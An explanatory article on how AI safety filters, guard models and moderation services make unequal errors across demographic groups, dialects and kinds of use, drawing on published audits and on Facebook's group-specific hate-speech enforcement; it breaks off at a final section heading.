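# Uneven accuracy of AI safety measures across groups of people and kinds of use

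## What it means for a safety measure to work unevenly

AI safety measures are the filters, trained refusals, age checks and alerts that developers add to a system to prevent harm. Each sorts inputs or people by whether they call for action, and its mistakes rarely fall evenly. A filter for hateful posts may catch nearly all the abuse aimed at one group but little more than half of the abuse aimed at another. It may also block one community's harmless posts far more often than everyone else's. Researchers study such differences by counting errors separately for each subgroup, meaning the people or traffic that share a demographic trait, a language or dialect, or a kind of use. Equal protection here means similar error rates across subgroups, not the clause of that name in the US Constitution.

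### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these measures contain a classifier, a model that takes an input and returns a score. A typical one is OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to screen text and images. For each of thirteen categories of harm, it returns a number between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. That makes sense because the score measures confidence that content belongs in a category, and such content can be harmless. For example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, and a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful topic.

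The system blocks, flags or alerts when the score is above the threshold, and takes no action when it is below. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if the same model is used with a threshold of 0.95. Raising the threshold generally keeps more legitimate email out of the spam folder but lets more spam through, and lowering it does the reverse.

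A miss is a harmful item or at-risk person that the measure fails to catch (most papers write "false negative"). A false alarm is a harmless item or person that it wrongly blocks or flags (a "false positive"). The rates that go with them have different denominators:

- Recall = harmful items caught ÷ all harmful items. The miss rate is whatever is left over.
- False alarm rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items.

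Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is a poor measure when harm is rare. Google points out that if only 1% of items are harmful, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

What a false alarm rate means in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are harmful. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate catches 90 of them and flags 9,999 harmless messages, so about 99 in every 100 flags are mistakes. If 10% of messages are harmful, only about 9 in every 100 of the same filter's flags are mistakes. Flags can therefore be less reliable for one group than for another even when the filter's error rates are identical for both. Several theorems about which kinds of equality are compatible depend on this fact.

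### A 30-point gap inside a good average

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 harmful items. Its recall is 90% on the 9,500 items that concern a majority group and 60% on the 500 that concern a minority.

| Group concerned | Harmful items | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 8,550 | 950 | 90% |
| Minority | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 8,850 | 1,150 | 88.5% |

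Overall coverage, meaning recall over all traffic, is 88.5%. That figure does not show that harm to the minority gets through four times as often as harm to the majority.

The overall figure also gives engineers little reason to fix the problem. If they raise minority recall to 90%, the filter catches 150 more items and overall coverage rises by 1.5 points, to 90%. They could catch the same number by raising majority recall from 90% to about 91.7%. A team judged only on the average has no reason to prefer the first fix, and if majority data is easier to get, it has a reason to prefer the second.

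Current models have real gaps of this kind, though the ones below are smaller. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models as hate speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group named. On the full suite, every model scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless items classified correctly. But two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

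The models' explanations also changed with the target group. They treated phrases like "women like you" as an attack on one individual, but treated the same phrase about trans people as abuse of a group. Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. The sentences are synthetic, so the figures describe the models' behaviour on a controlled test, not on a live platform. But because the test keeps the wording the same across groups, differences in how abuse of women is worded cannot explain the gap.

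### Where the gaps come from

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the term "biased data", the usual explanation for uneven accuracy, covers too many problems to be useful, because they need different repairs. In their hypothetical example, an engineer builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more images of women, and the results for women improve. Her co-worker has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings and scores women low. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the ratings themselves were the problem.

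The smile detector had too few training examples of women. This kind of shortage can occur even in a fair sample. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for it. Many samples are also unfair. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a standard image dataset in which about 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on images from countries such as Pakistan and India in several categories, including "bridegroom". Test sets can also include too few examples of some groups. Darker-skinned women accounted for only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so failing on them had very little effect on a system's ranking.

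The hiring model's problem was its labels, and safety classifiers can have the same problem because they learn from people's judgements of what is harmful. Those judgements vary systematically. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which annotators with a strong tendency to put themselves down marked significantly more messages as harmful than others did.

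In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) estimated how the make-up of a moderation team affects the protection each group receives. They used the removal judgements of 16,221 US respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan to simulate teams with different demographics, then measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group would disappear. As men's share of the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A pool that mirrored the US population narrowed most gaps but did not close them all. In each of four realistic pools, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The study measures protection by each group's own sense of what is toxic, which is open to dispute, and it does not simulate any particular platform. Still, these gaps can arise without ill will from anyone, and collecting more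 labels from the same pool would only reproduce them.

A third cause is that classifiers use surface features as a proxy for harm. A classifier learns whatever separates harmful from harmless examples in its training data, often a particular word. If the name of a group appears mostly in abusive examples, the classifier learns to treat the name as evidence of abuse. OpenAI says its moderation model may have this bias in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). To reduce it, OpenAI trained the model on template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the slot with a demographic group to make a hateful example and with a random object, such as a black blanket, to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version also improved its overall detection of hate, raising the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.417 to 0.551.

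Word-based detection can also miss harm that involves no tell-tale words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the constructed example "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult might send that to a 13-year-old, but so might an older sibling planning a surprise present. A filter that scores only the text has to flag both messages or pass both.

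Sometimes a harm looks different in different groups, and then extra data may not help. One example is software that screens social media posts for signs of depression. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* summarises research in which use of the word "I" was associated with depression in White people but not in Black people. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) reproduces the underlying results, by Rai and colleagues. A model trained on White users' language made predictions that correlated with depression at 0.392 for White users and 0.132 for Black users. Training on Black users' language instead did not improve the correlation for Black users, which was 0.126.

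De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook posts are public, that many people hide illness in public, and that prejudice gives Black users further reason to do so. Signs of depression might well appear in their private conversations. This is a good objection to claims about Black people's language in general, but it does little to support running alerts on public posts, since those alerts would miss signs that appear only in private.

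The last cause is a single threshold tuned on the average across groups. A model can rank harmful content above harmless content equally well in every group and still make unequal errors if one group's scores are higher overall. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, which is only an analogy for safety filters. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups within two hospitals across 117 chest X-ray models. Ranking quality did not differ significantly between the groups in any model. At the shared threshold, however, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding.

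Sabadin and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern when they tested a multilingual toxicity classifier on HateCheck and its versions in other languages. The classifier's typical score for harmless test cases was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 41.9% of the harmless cases in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, and missed 54.3% of implicit hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. The shared threshold was only part of the problem, since the classifier also ranked cases poorly in both languages.

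Developers often leave the threshold at 0.5 out of habit. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a study of languages and cultures in Southeast Asia, tested two guard models, which are separate models that label a chatbot's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. They balanced errors best at a threshold of about 0.1. Setting a separate threshold for each group does not always work. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that a threshold fitted on English exceeded the permitted error rate in all 15 languages of one language-understanding test. It found a language-specific threshold for only three of the 15, and all three exceeded the limit on new items.

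### Unprotected and wrongly restricted

A safety measure's misses and false alarms often harm different people. Missing a hateful post leaves the post's target unprotected, while blocking a harmless one restricts a writer who did nothing wrong. Researchers studying hate speech therefore have to specify whether they sort posts by whom the posts attack or by who wrote them, because a filter could be fair across one set of groups and unfair across the other.

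A safety measure can flag harmless content or miss harmful content, and a low rate of one error is weak evidence of a low rate of the other. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, gives an example of each error. A harmless statement about the writer's own identity was flagged, while a sentence calling for disabled children to be kept out of public schools passed because it contained no slur. Specialised guard models raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark than general-purpose models on average, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items.

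A safety measure can fail the same group in two ways, by flagging harmless speech and by missing abuse. When Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard, a guard model trained on seventeen languages, it flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic cases and missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic. In nine other languages it missed between 0.7% and 5.7%. Native speakers could tell the Arabic cases apart fairly well, so the task was possible. However, the harmless cases were deliberately written to resemble hate, such as posts that quote abuse in order to answer it, and the model flagged more than half of them in every language. According to the paper's tests, the differences between languages in false alarms were no larger than chance would produce, but the differences in misses were. The safer reading is that PolyGuard over-flags everyone and also protects Arabic speakers less. All three authors disclose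 ties to a company that sells detection of harmful behaviour, but they tested open models on public data and none of the company's products.

An audit that counts only one kind of error can be badly misleading. On Hindi written in Latin script, another guard model in the same study, the larger Qwen3Guard, flagged 19.9% of the harmless cases, the lowest share of any of the eleven languages, but missed 77.1% of the implicit hate, the highest share. An auditor who counted only false alarms would have concluded that the model treated Hindi speakers best.

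A subgroup can be a kind of use as well as a group of people. One example is counter-speech, which quotes or cites abuse to oppose it. The smallest guard model in the study flagged 64% to 66% of counter-speech. The people who write it may have nothing in common except their purpose. The same goes for film editors who work on war scenes and toxicologists who ask about poisons. Errors on uses like these would not show up in demographic records.

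Medical AI offers a hint of how much such records can leave out. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers let an algorithm search for subgroups in the data instead of relying on recorded categories. The subgroups it found differed more than the recorded ones, with accuracy from 0.61 to 0.92, although differences in how common the disease was may explain part of the spread. A safety measure could treat men and women alike, and every language alike, and still fail a use that nobody thought to count. (Small subgroups also give noisy estimates, so some apparent gaps are accidents of sampling.)

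In the worked example, engineers could close the gap in recall by raising the minority's figure to 90% or by letting the majority's fall to 60%. Letting it fall, known as levelling down, would let through another 2,850 harmful items and help nobody. The options in between are harder to choose among. A lower threshold for content that concerns the minority, for example, would catch more abuse but probably also block more harmless posts that mention the same people. OpenAI's template sentences suggest that at least some gaps can be closed without making the measure less accurate elsewhere. For each filter, refusal or age check, the question is whether developers can close the gap without weakening protection for someone else.

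## Toxicity filters and non-standard English

Toxicity filters score text for abuse, and researchers have studied their uneven errors for longer than those of most other safety measures. Early studies found false alarms on comments that named a minority group and on comments in African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Newer tests suggest that the group names themselves matter less than they seemed to, at least in recent language models, but dialect still matters a good deal.

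### Names of groups

Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that harmless uses of words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish" raise a classifier's false alarm rate for those groups, as Badhe and Tiwari (2026) recount in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), at Google's Jigsaw unit, looked for the same fault with real comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They published a large test set in which crowdworkers had marked references to identities, and used it to look for biases in existing public models.

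Borkan and colleagues also proposed measures that do not depend on a threshold. Suppose harmless comments about gay people mostly score around 0.4, and other harmless comments around 0.1. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes both, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks most of the comments about gay people and almost none of the others. An audit of false alarms at 0.5 would have missed this difference. Their measures compare the whole spread of scores for each group, which reveals the difference before anyone picks a threshold.

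### From annotators' labels to a filter's scores

Dialect is harder to study than names because no single word identifies it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned this correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data. All five labeled tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

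A higher flag rate doesn't by itself show an error, since one collection of tweets might contain more abuse than the other. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) estimates how likely each tweet in one large dataset was to be in African American English and sorts the tweets by topic. Two topics were especially common among the tweets labelled abusive, and one of them was strongly associated with the dialect. This helps locate where the dialect and the label coincide, but it doesn't show whether the annotators misread the tweets.

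In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English. The label therefore depended partly on what the annotator knew about the writer's dialect. The experiment does not prove which label was right, but someone who knows the dialect knows more about what the words mean, so I expect most people would trust that person's label if they had to choose.

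When annotators read an ordinary expression as rude, they mark the tweet offensive. The model then learns that such expressions predict the label "offensive" and gives a higher score to new tweets that contain them, so some harmless tweets cross the threshold for being classified as offensive.

Standard testing can miss this disparity because the same kind of annotators usually label both the training and test data. Suppose they wrongly mark as offensive 200 of every 1,000 harmless tweets in African American English and 100 of every 1,000 in standard English. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will score no false alarms on the test, although its actual false alarm rates are 20% and 10%. Counting errors by subgroup, the usual way to find a gap, would not reveal this difference.

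### Commercial moderation services

The early studies mostly tested research models. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four services that companies can buy or use online: OpenAI's moderation service (an older, text-only version), Google's Perspective, Google's Cloud Natural Language and Clarifai. They compared how often each service flagged comments about different groups, using only comments from Jigsaw's labelled data that mention a single identity.

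All four services had their largest gaps on sexual orientation, and OpenAI's had the largest gaps overall. Its flag rates for comments about heterosexual people and comments about other orientations differed by 13.2 percentage points. The gap was 7.4 points for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for types of disability. Looking at one trait at a time can understate the problem. On comments that mention both gender and sexual orientation, the gap for orientation rose to 17.1 points.

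These are gaps in flag rates, not in errors. If comments about gay people in this dataset are more often abusive, even a perfect filter would show a gap. The published figures are absolute differences, so they don't show the direction of the gap either. Achara and Chhabra partly address this by repeating the comparison on comments that a separate model rated as negative towards the group, but negative comments can also differ in how abusive they are. The measure also leaves out accuracy. Their baseline, which labels comments safe or unsafe at random, shows almost no gap even though it is useless as a filter. Google Cloud Natural Language came close to that baseline, and it also flagged far more comments than the other services.

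Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective fairer on these measures and Google Cloud Natural Language less fair. Perspective's documentation recommends 0.7 or higher, so the main results probably understate how fair it is when used as recommended.

A second experiment in the same audit, designed to test robustness, is more relevant to non-standard English. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each comment, and most of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service, Perspective and Clarifai had flagged then passed. The rewriting mostly smoothed the style. For example, a comment asking "dude" what the hell was wrong with him passed once the question began "What in the world". When the researchers checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand, 84 were still harmful after the rewrite. The filters were evidently reacting in part to rough wording, which helps people who are abusive in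 polished English and disadvantages people whose ordinary English sounds rough to an outsider.

### The same request in five dialects

To separate the effect of dialect from that of content, a researcher needs the same message in standard English and in the dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) built such pairs in *Not Safe for All* to test the filters around image generators. They started with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, of which 2,216 asked for harmful images and 2,400 described harmless scenes. They then used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts.

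They ran the prompts through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a stored list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: false alarm rate | LatentGuard: recall | OpenAI: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
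| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

The filters fail in opposite directions. NSFW-T blocks harmless requests in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same requests in standard English. OpenAI's service almost never raises a false alarm in any variety (about 0.2% of harmless prompts), but it misses somewhat more harmful requests in most of the dialects. That increase is small compared with the 70% it misses in standard English. LatentGuard catches more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, but the extra flags are correct because the prompts are harmful. The difference is still unequal treatment, and it may well come from the same crude reaction to wording.

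Any unusual text might confuse a filter, so the researchers added a control with typos. They measured how far each dialect version had moved from the original in CLIP, a model that represents text as numbers and that many image generators use to read prompts. Then they added random misspellings to the standard prompt until it had moved equally far, and ran the filter on that. Subtracting the effect of the typos leaves the part specific to dialect:

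bias gap = (change caused by dialect) − (change caused by typos)

The largest gap in the study was 28.29 points (28.17 − (−0.12)), for NSFW-T's false alarms in Chicano English. One harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

The typo control is convincing for NSFW-T and less so for the other filters. Typos raised LatentGuard's false alarm rate by 3.1 points and African American English raised it by 4.3, so most of that increase may be a reaction to unfamiliar text in general. OpenAI's recall fell by 4.6 points for Jamaican English and by 2.8 for typos, so most of that loss may have the same cause.

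Kim and colleagues also note that Indian English barely changed any filter's results. They take this as evidence that filters wrongly attribute toxicity to the features of marginalised dialects, not to unfamiliar grammar in general. I doubt that the data support this conclusion. Jamaican English halved NSFW-T's false alarm rate, which is hard to reconcile with a general penalty on marginalised dialects. Particular words and spellings that the filter happened to learn would explain the pattern at least as well.

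A bigger weakness is that no native speaker wrote or checked the prompts. In one published example GPT-5.4 turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell", and in the skateboard prompt a "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff". Some of the measured penalty may therefore come from slang that the model added and that real speakers might not use. The researchers translated every prompt back into standard English and found that meaning and toxicity had hardly changed, but translating back would tend to remove such additions. The figures are better treated as evidence that NSFW-T reacts strongly to informal markers than as estimates of the rates that real speakers would face.

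Without any safety measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images whose toxicity scores differed by less than two points (out of 100 or more) between dialects, so the image generator was not the source of the problem. PromptGuard, an add-on safety measure that attaches a learned safety instruction to the prompt, made the image match a harmless request less closely in about 20% of cases in standard English and in 40% to 50% of cases in every dialect. The measure is a drop in similarity between request and image, which can also reflect a mere change of style. Safe Latent Diffusion, another add-on, steers the image while the generator is producing it, and it reduced the match for fewer than 1% of harmless requests in every dialect.

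Safe Latent Diffusion's even treatment of dialects is not enough reason for developers to prefer it, because the evenness is partly a result of how little the method does. By one of the study's image classifiers, between 78% and 88% of the harmful images were still harmful after Safe Latent Diffusion had intervened, compared with 1% to 9% for PromptGuard.

Kim and colleagues also tested a fix. They first trained the kind of classifier behind NSFW-T on standard English only, and it reproduced the problem. Average accuracy was 95%, but accuracy in the worst group was 68%, where a group is either the harmful or the harmless text in one variety of English. False alarm rates for dialects differed from the rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. They then trained the classifier on equal shares of all six varieties, keeping the total amount of data the same. The gap in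 false alarms disappeared, worst-group accuracy reached 99.95%, and average accuracy rose as well.

About 40 dialect prompts, 1% of the training prompts, were enough to bring the average gap below 0.2 points. At 0.5%, the gap was 5.2 points with ordinary training. Drawing training batches so that every group appeared equally often cut it to 3.0, and a more complex method that also optimises for the worst group cut it to 2.9. Results at 0.5% varied so much between training runs that the difference between these two methods is not meaningful, and even the improvement over ordinary training is uncertain.

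I would not expect 40 examples to fix a filter in actual use. The harmful prompts came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from a collection of photo captions, so a classifier could do well by telling the two sources apart. The near-perfect accuracy suggests that the task was easy. The experiment does show that this type of model doesn't have to treat dialects unequally, but it leaves open whether retraining works as a general remedy.

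### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song's identity-swap study kept the wording and changed only the group, whereas Kim and colleagues kept the meaning and changed the wording. Wang and Song calculate "excess error" by taking the model's error on one group's version of each template (1 if wrong, 0 if right), subtracting its average error on the other six versions, and averaging the result over all templates. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless.

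The results for false alarms weaken part of the earlier account. On the full test suite, one of the four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The word "Black" itself seems to explain only part of this gap. When the sentences were identical except for the group named, the model's false-alarm rate was only 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), a difference of three or four sentences among the 96 harmless templates.

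Most of the raw gap came from the test's content. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, words that began as insults but that members of the group now use among themselves without contempt. The suite's 81 templates with reclaimed slurs cover only some groups, which in effect made the statements about Black people harder to classify than those about Muslims.

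This result means that a gap in false alarms is no longer good evidence, on its own, that a model is reacting to a group's name. The same caution applies to any raw comparison between groups, including the flag rates in the audit of commercial services. The result doesn't show that Dixon and colleagues were wrong about the classifiers of 2018, because Wang and Song tested four recent language models, all from Chinese developers.

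False alarms on reclaimed slurs are still mistakes, and they fall on particular communities. If a filter blocks a Black user's joke with a friend, the harm to that user is the same even if the filter would have blocked the same word from anyone. Holding the wording fixed is the right way to test whether a model reacts to a name, but not to find out who gets blocked, because groups write differently and the test removes that difference by design. The study didn't compare dialects, so its results don't affect the findings of Sap and Davidson.

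The results for misses differed from those for false alarms, because the gap for women remained after the control, as did a smaller one for immigrants in one model. HateCheck found in 2021 that classifiers based on BERT, an earlier language model, made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. The same weakness persists five years later in models of a completely different kind.

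Hy4 Preview, the model with the largest gap, missed 32 hateful statements about women, including plain expressions of disgust such as "Women are just so sickening". It explained away abuse of women as a personal matter in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song could compare.

Adding HateCheck's written definition to the prompt did not close the gap for women, and it widened the gap for immigrants. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition does not list immigration status, and on those grounds the model missed 13 statements that it had previously caught.

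On these sentences, there is stronger evidence that these models miss too much abuse of women than that they flag too much text involving minorities, which older research led people to see as the main problem with toxicity filters. A developer who responded to that research by making a filter less likely to flag text that names a group could easily cause it to miss more abuse of women.

### Written exceptions

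Reclaimed slurs seem to need an exception, but moderation policies rarely spell out their exceptions. Badhe and Tiwari propose a system, LEDGER, that learns them without changing the official policy or the moderating model. A second, stronger model uses up to 480 labelled posts to write about ten additional rules. Each rule includes the conditions under which it does not apply, and the moderating model checks the exceptions before the rules for violations.

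During training, the moderating model cites the rule behind each decision. This lets LEDGER count how many errors each rule fixes and how many correct decisions it turns into errors, then keep, rewrite or delete the rule accordingly.

The added rules reduced false flags on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. The test set included 137 posts that mentioned one of eight groups and that annotators had not labelled as hate speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 56 of them (40.88%) as hate speech with the policy alone and 23 (16.79%) with the added rules. Its F1 for hate speech, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 72.0 to 77.4, so the improvement did not come from failing to flag actual hate speech. The rules also helped two other models that had not been used to write them.

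The structure of the rules seems to matter. When the stronger model wrote a plain list of corrections, false alarms against minority groups on the same posts fell even further, to 7.3%, the lowest rate in the study. But the F1 for hate speech dropped to 57.7, and the list introduced 96 errors while fixing 89.

On a second dataset, Social Bias Frames, the policy alone mostly missed implied prejudice, so LEDGER wrote more rules to catch it. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but the false alarm rate for posts about minority groups also rose, from 7.41% to 18.52%. The test had only 27 such posts, so this is an increase from two false alarms to five and could be chance. The method also permits some increase, since LEDGER penalises a set of rules only when this rate rises by more than ten points. When no increase was tolerated, there were still four false alarms, and the overall score fell slightly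 below that of the policy alone.

LEDGER's benefit for reclaimed slurs is less clear than the headline figures suggest. One of the HateXplain rules exempts reclaimed language in "benign in-group camaraderie", unless the post expresses hostility towards a group. In training, the model cited this rule on 54 posts and was right about 39 of them. The rule fixed 15 errors and caused 10. None of the fixes corrected a post about one of the eight groups that had been wrongly labelled as hate speech.

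Two other rules were responsible for 22 of the 23 fixes of that kind, and both move a post from "hate speech" to "offensive", not to "normal". One covers slurs used as casual insults, and the other covers abrasive complaints and stereotypes about groups, including migrants. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from giving rude posts a less severe label. That improves accuracy, but it falls short of protecting harmless speech in a community's own way of speaking.

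Even with better rules, a moderating model can't reliably identify reclaimed slurs, because whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking and to whom, and the model receives only the post. The rules also come from annotators' labels, so if the annotators misread a dialect, the exceptions will repeat the mistake, however clear and official they sound.

### Filters on training data

Developers also use toxicity filters to clean web text before training a language model on it. A false alarm at this stage removes harmless text from the training data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four such filters and three guard models on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

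The reported flag rates differ widely between groups. A list of sexual words that developers used to clean C4, a training dataset, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people. All three guard models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans.

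The researchers calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The word list, which consists of sexual vocabulary, had flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences in that set, so it is not so surprising that Llama Guard flagged them too. Llama Guard's figure does not mean that it flags nearly every mention of Central Americans, and the gaps for women and transgender people may partly have the same explanation.

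The crude word list produced the large gap, while a classifier from the Dolma project, trained on Jigsaw's comments, flagged slightly fewer of the sentences about transgender people (20.5%) than of those about cisgender people (23.0%). A word list can't distinguish pornography from sex education, and Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such lists suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators.

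Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes the characters in a story, including an African-American drag queen. These figures are not false alarm rates for the whole web, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, the students weighed the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, and their agreement with each other was only moderate. But even a much lower rate of unnecessary removal would take a lot of text out of a web-scale training set, and the losses would not be random. Stranisci and colleagues cite 2021 research in which similar filtering made language models perform worse for the communities whose words it removed.

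## Facebook's decision to enforce hate-speech rules differently by target group

By October 2020 Facebook had stopped automatically deleting insults aimed at White people, men and Americans. These insults still broke its rules, and users could still report them. But engineers had changed the software to give them low priority and focus on slurs against minorities. Until then the company, now called Meta, had applied the same rule to every target group, which its own researchers had found protected some groups much better than others. The researchers mainly blamed the rule itself and the software's tendency to catch whatever was most common, rather than biased training labels, the cause usually suspected in toxicity filters.

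Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from two Washington Post investigations of internal documents. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) described the change. A second report, carried by the Press Herald in November 2021, described a larger proposal that executives had turned down. Some of the detail comes from anonymous employees, but Facebook's spokespeople confirmed that the project existed and that the company adopted part of it.

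### One rule for every target

Facebook banned attacks on people over race, sex, sexuality and other "protected characteristics". The ban applied equally to every race and sex, so Facebook treated "White people are stupid" the same as a racist slur.

This "race-blind" approach could give odd results. MPR News' *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (2017), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared two posts. In one, a US congressman called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and moderators left it up. In the other, the poet Didi Delgado wrote "All white people are racist", and Facebook removed it and disabled her account for a week. The guidelines protected whole groups but not subsets of them, so they covered White people but not "radicalized" Muslims.

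Facebook introduced software to detect hate speech in 2015, and in mid-2019 it began letting the software delete posts without human review. According to the Press Herald, the company barred the software from deleting many slurs because it couldn't reliably tell abuse from friendly use within a community. This protected people who had reclaimed a slur, but it also left up slurs meant to abuse those same people. Meanwhile, the software was catching many milder, more frequent phrases such as "men are pigs".

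Facebook's published figures did not show this difference. Of the comments that Facebook determined to be hate speech, the share its software detected before anyone reported them rose from 65% in mid-2019 to 95% by December 2020. This share is not recall, because it excludes abuse that neither the software nor a user ever flagged. A filter can raise it by finding more comments like "men are pigs" and still miss most slurs.

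### What Facebook's researchers found

Black users had been complaining since at least 2017 that Facebook suspended their accounts for discussing discrimination while abuse of Black people spread. Facebook investigated the complaints in an internal study called Project Vibe, which included interviews in Black users' homes and ended in early 2018. Employees who worked on the study told the Post that little happened afterwards, though Facebook says it eventually followed up on many of the study's proposals.

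A large team spent two years on the "worst of the worst" project, or WoW. In 2019 the researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 real examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The researchers expected objections from executives who were wary of offending conservatives, so they also sought out White conservatives in Southern states, whose answers were much the same.

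Facebook's software mostly found hate speech other than the kind users reported as most harmful. According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust about White people and men. But 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 attacked four groups: Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. During the protests over the killing of George Floyd in June 2020, the three derogatory terms that the software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker".

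None of these figures is an error rate. The 90% describes what the software removed, most of which did break the rules as written, while the 55% describes what users chose to report. The period the 90% covers is also unclear. To show that the filter missed more attacks on Black people, researchers would need to know what share of the attacks on each group it caught, and neither report gives this. Still, a filter that even loosely reflected users' sense of harm would be very unlikely to produce that 90%.

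The race-blind rule also affected writers, because describing racism often means criticising White people, and the software often deleted such posts. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, told the Post that she and others had learned to type "wipipo" instead of "white". In 2019, an independent civil rights audit commissioned by Facebook reported that the company was removing posts in which people spoke out about discrimination. The rule about insults to White people therefore heavily affected Black authors, which an audit that sorted posts only by target would not have shown.

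### What executives accepted and rejected

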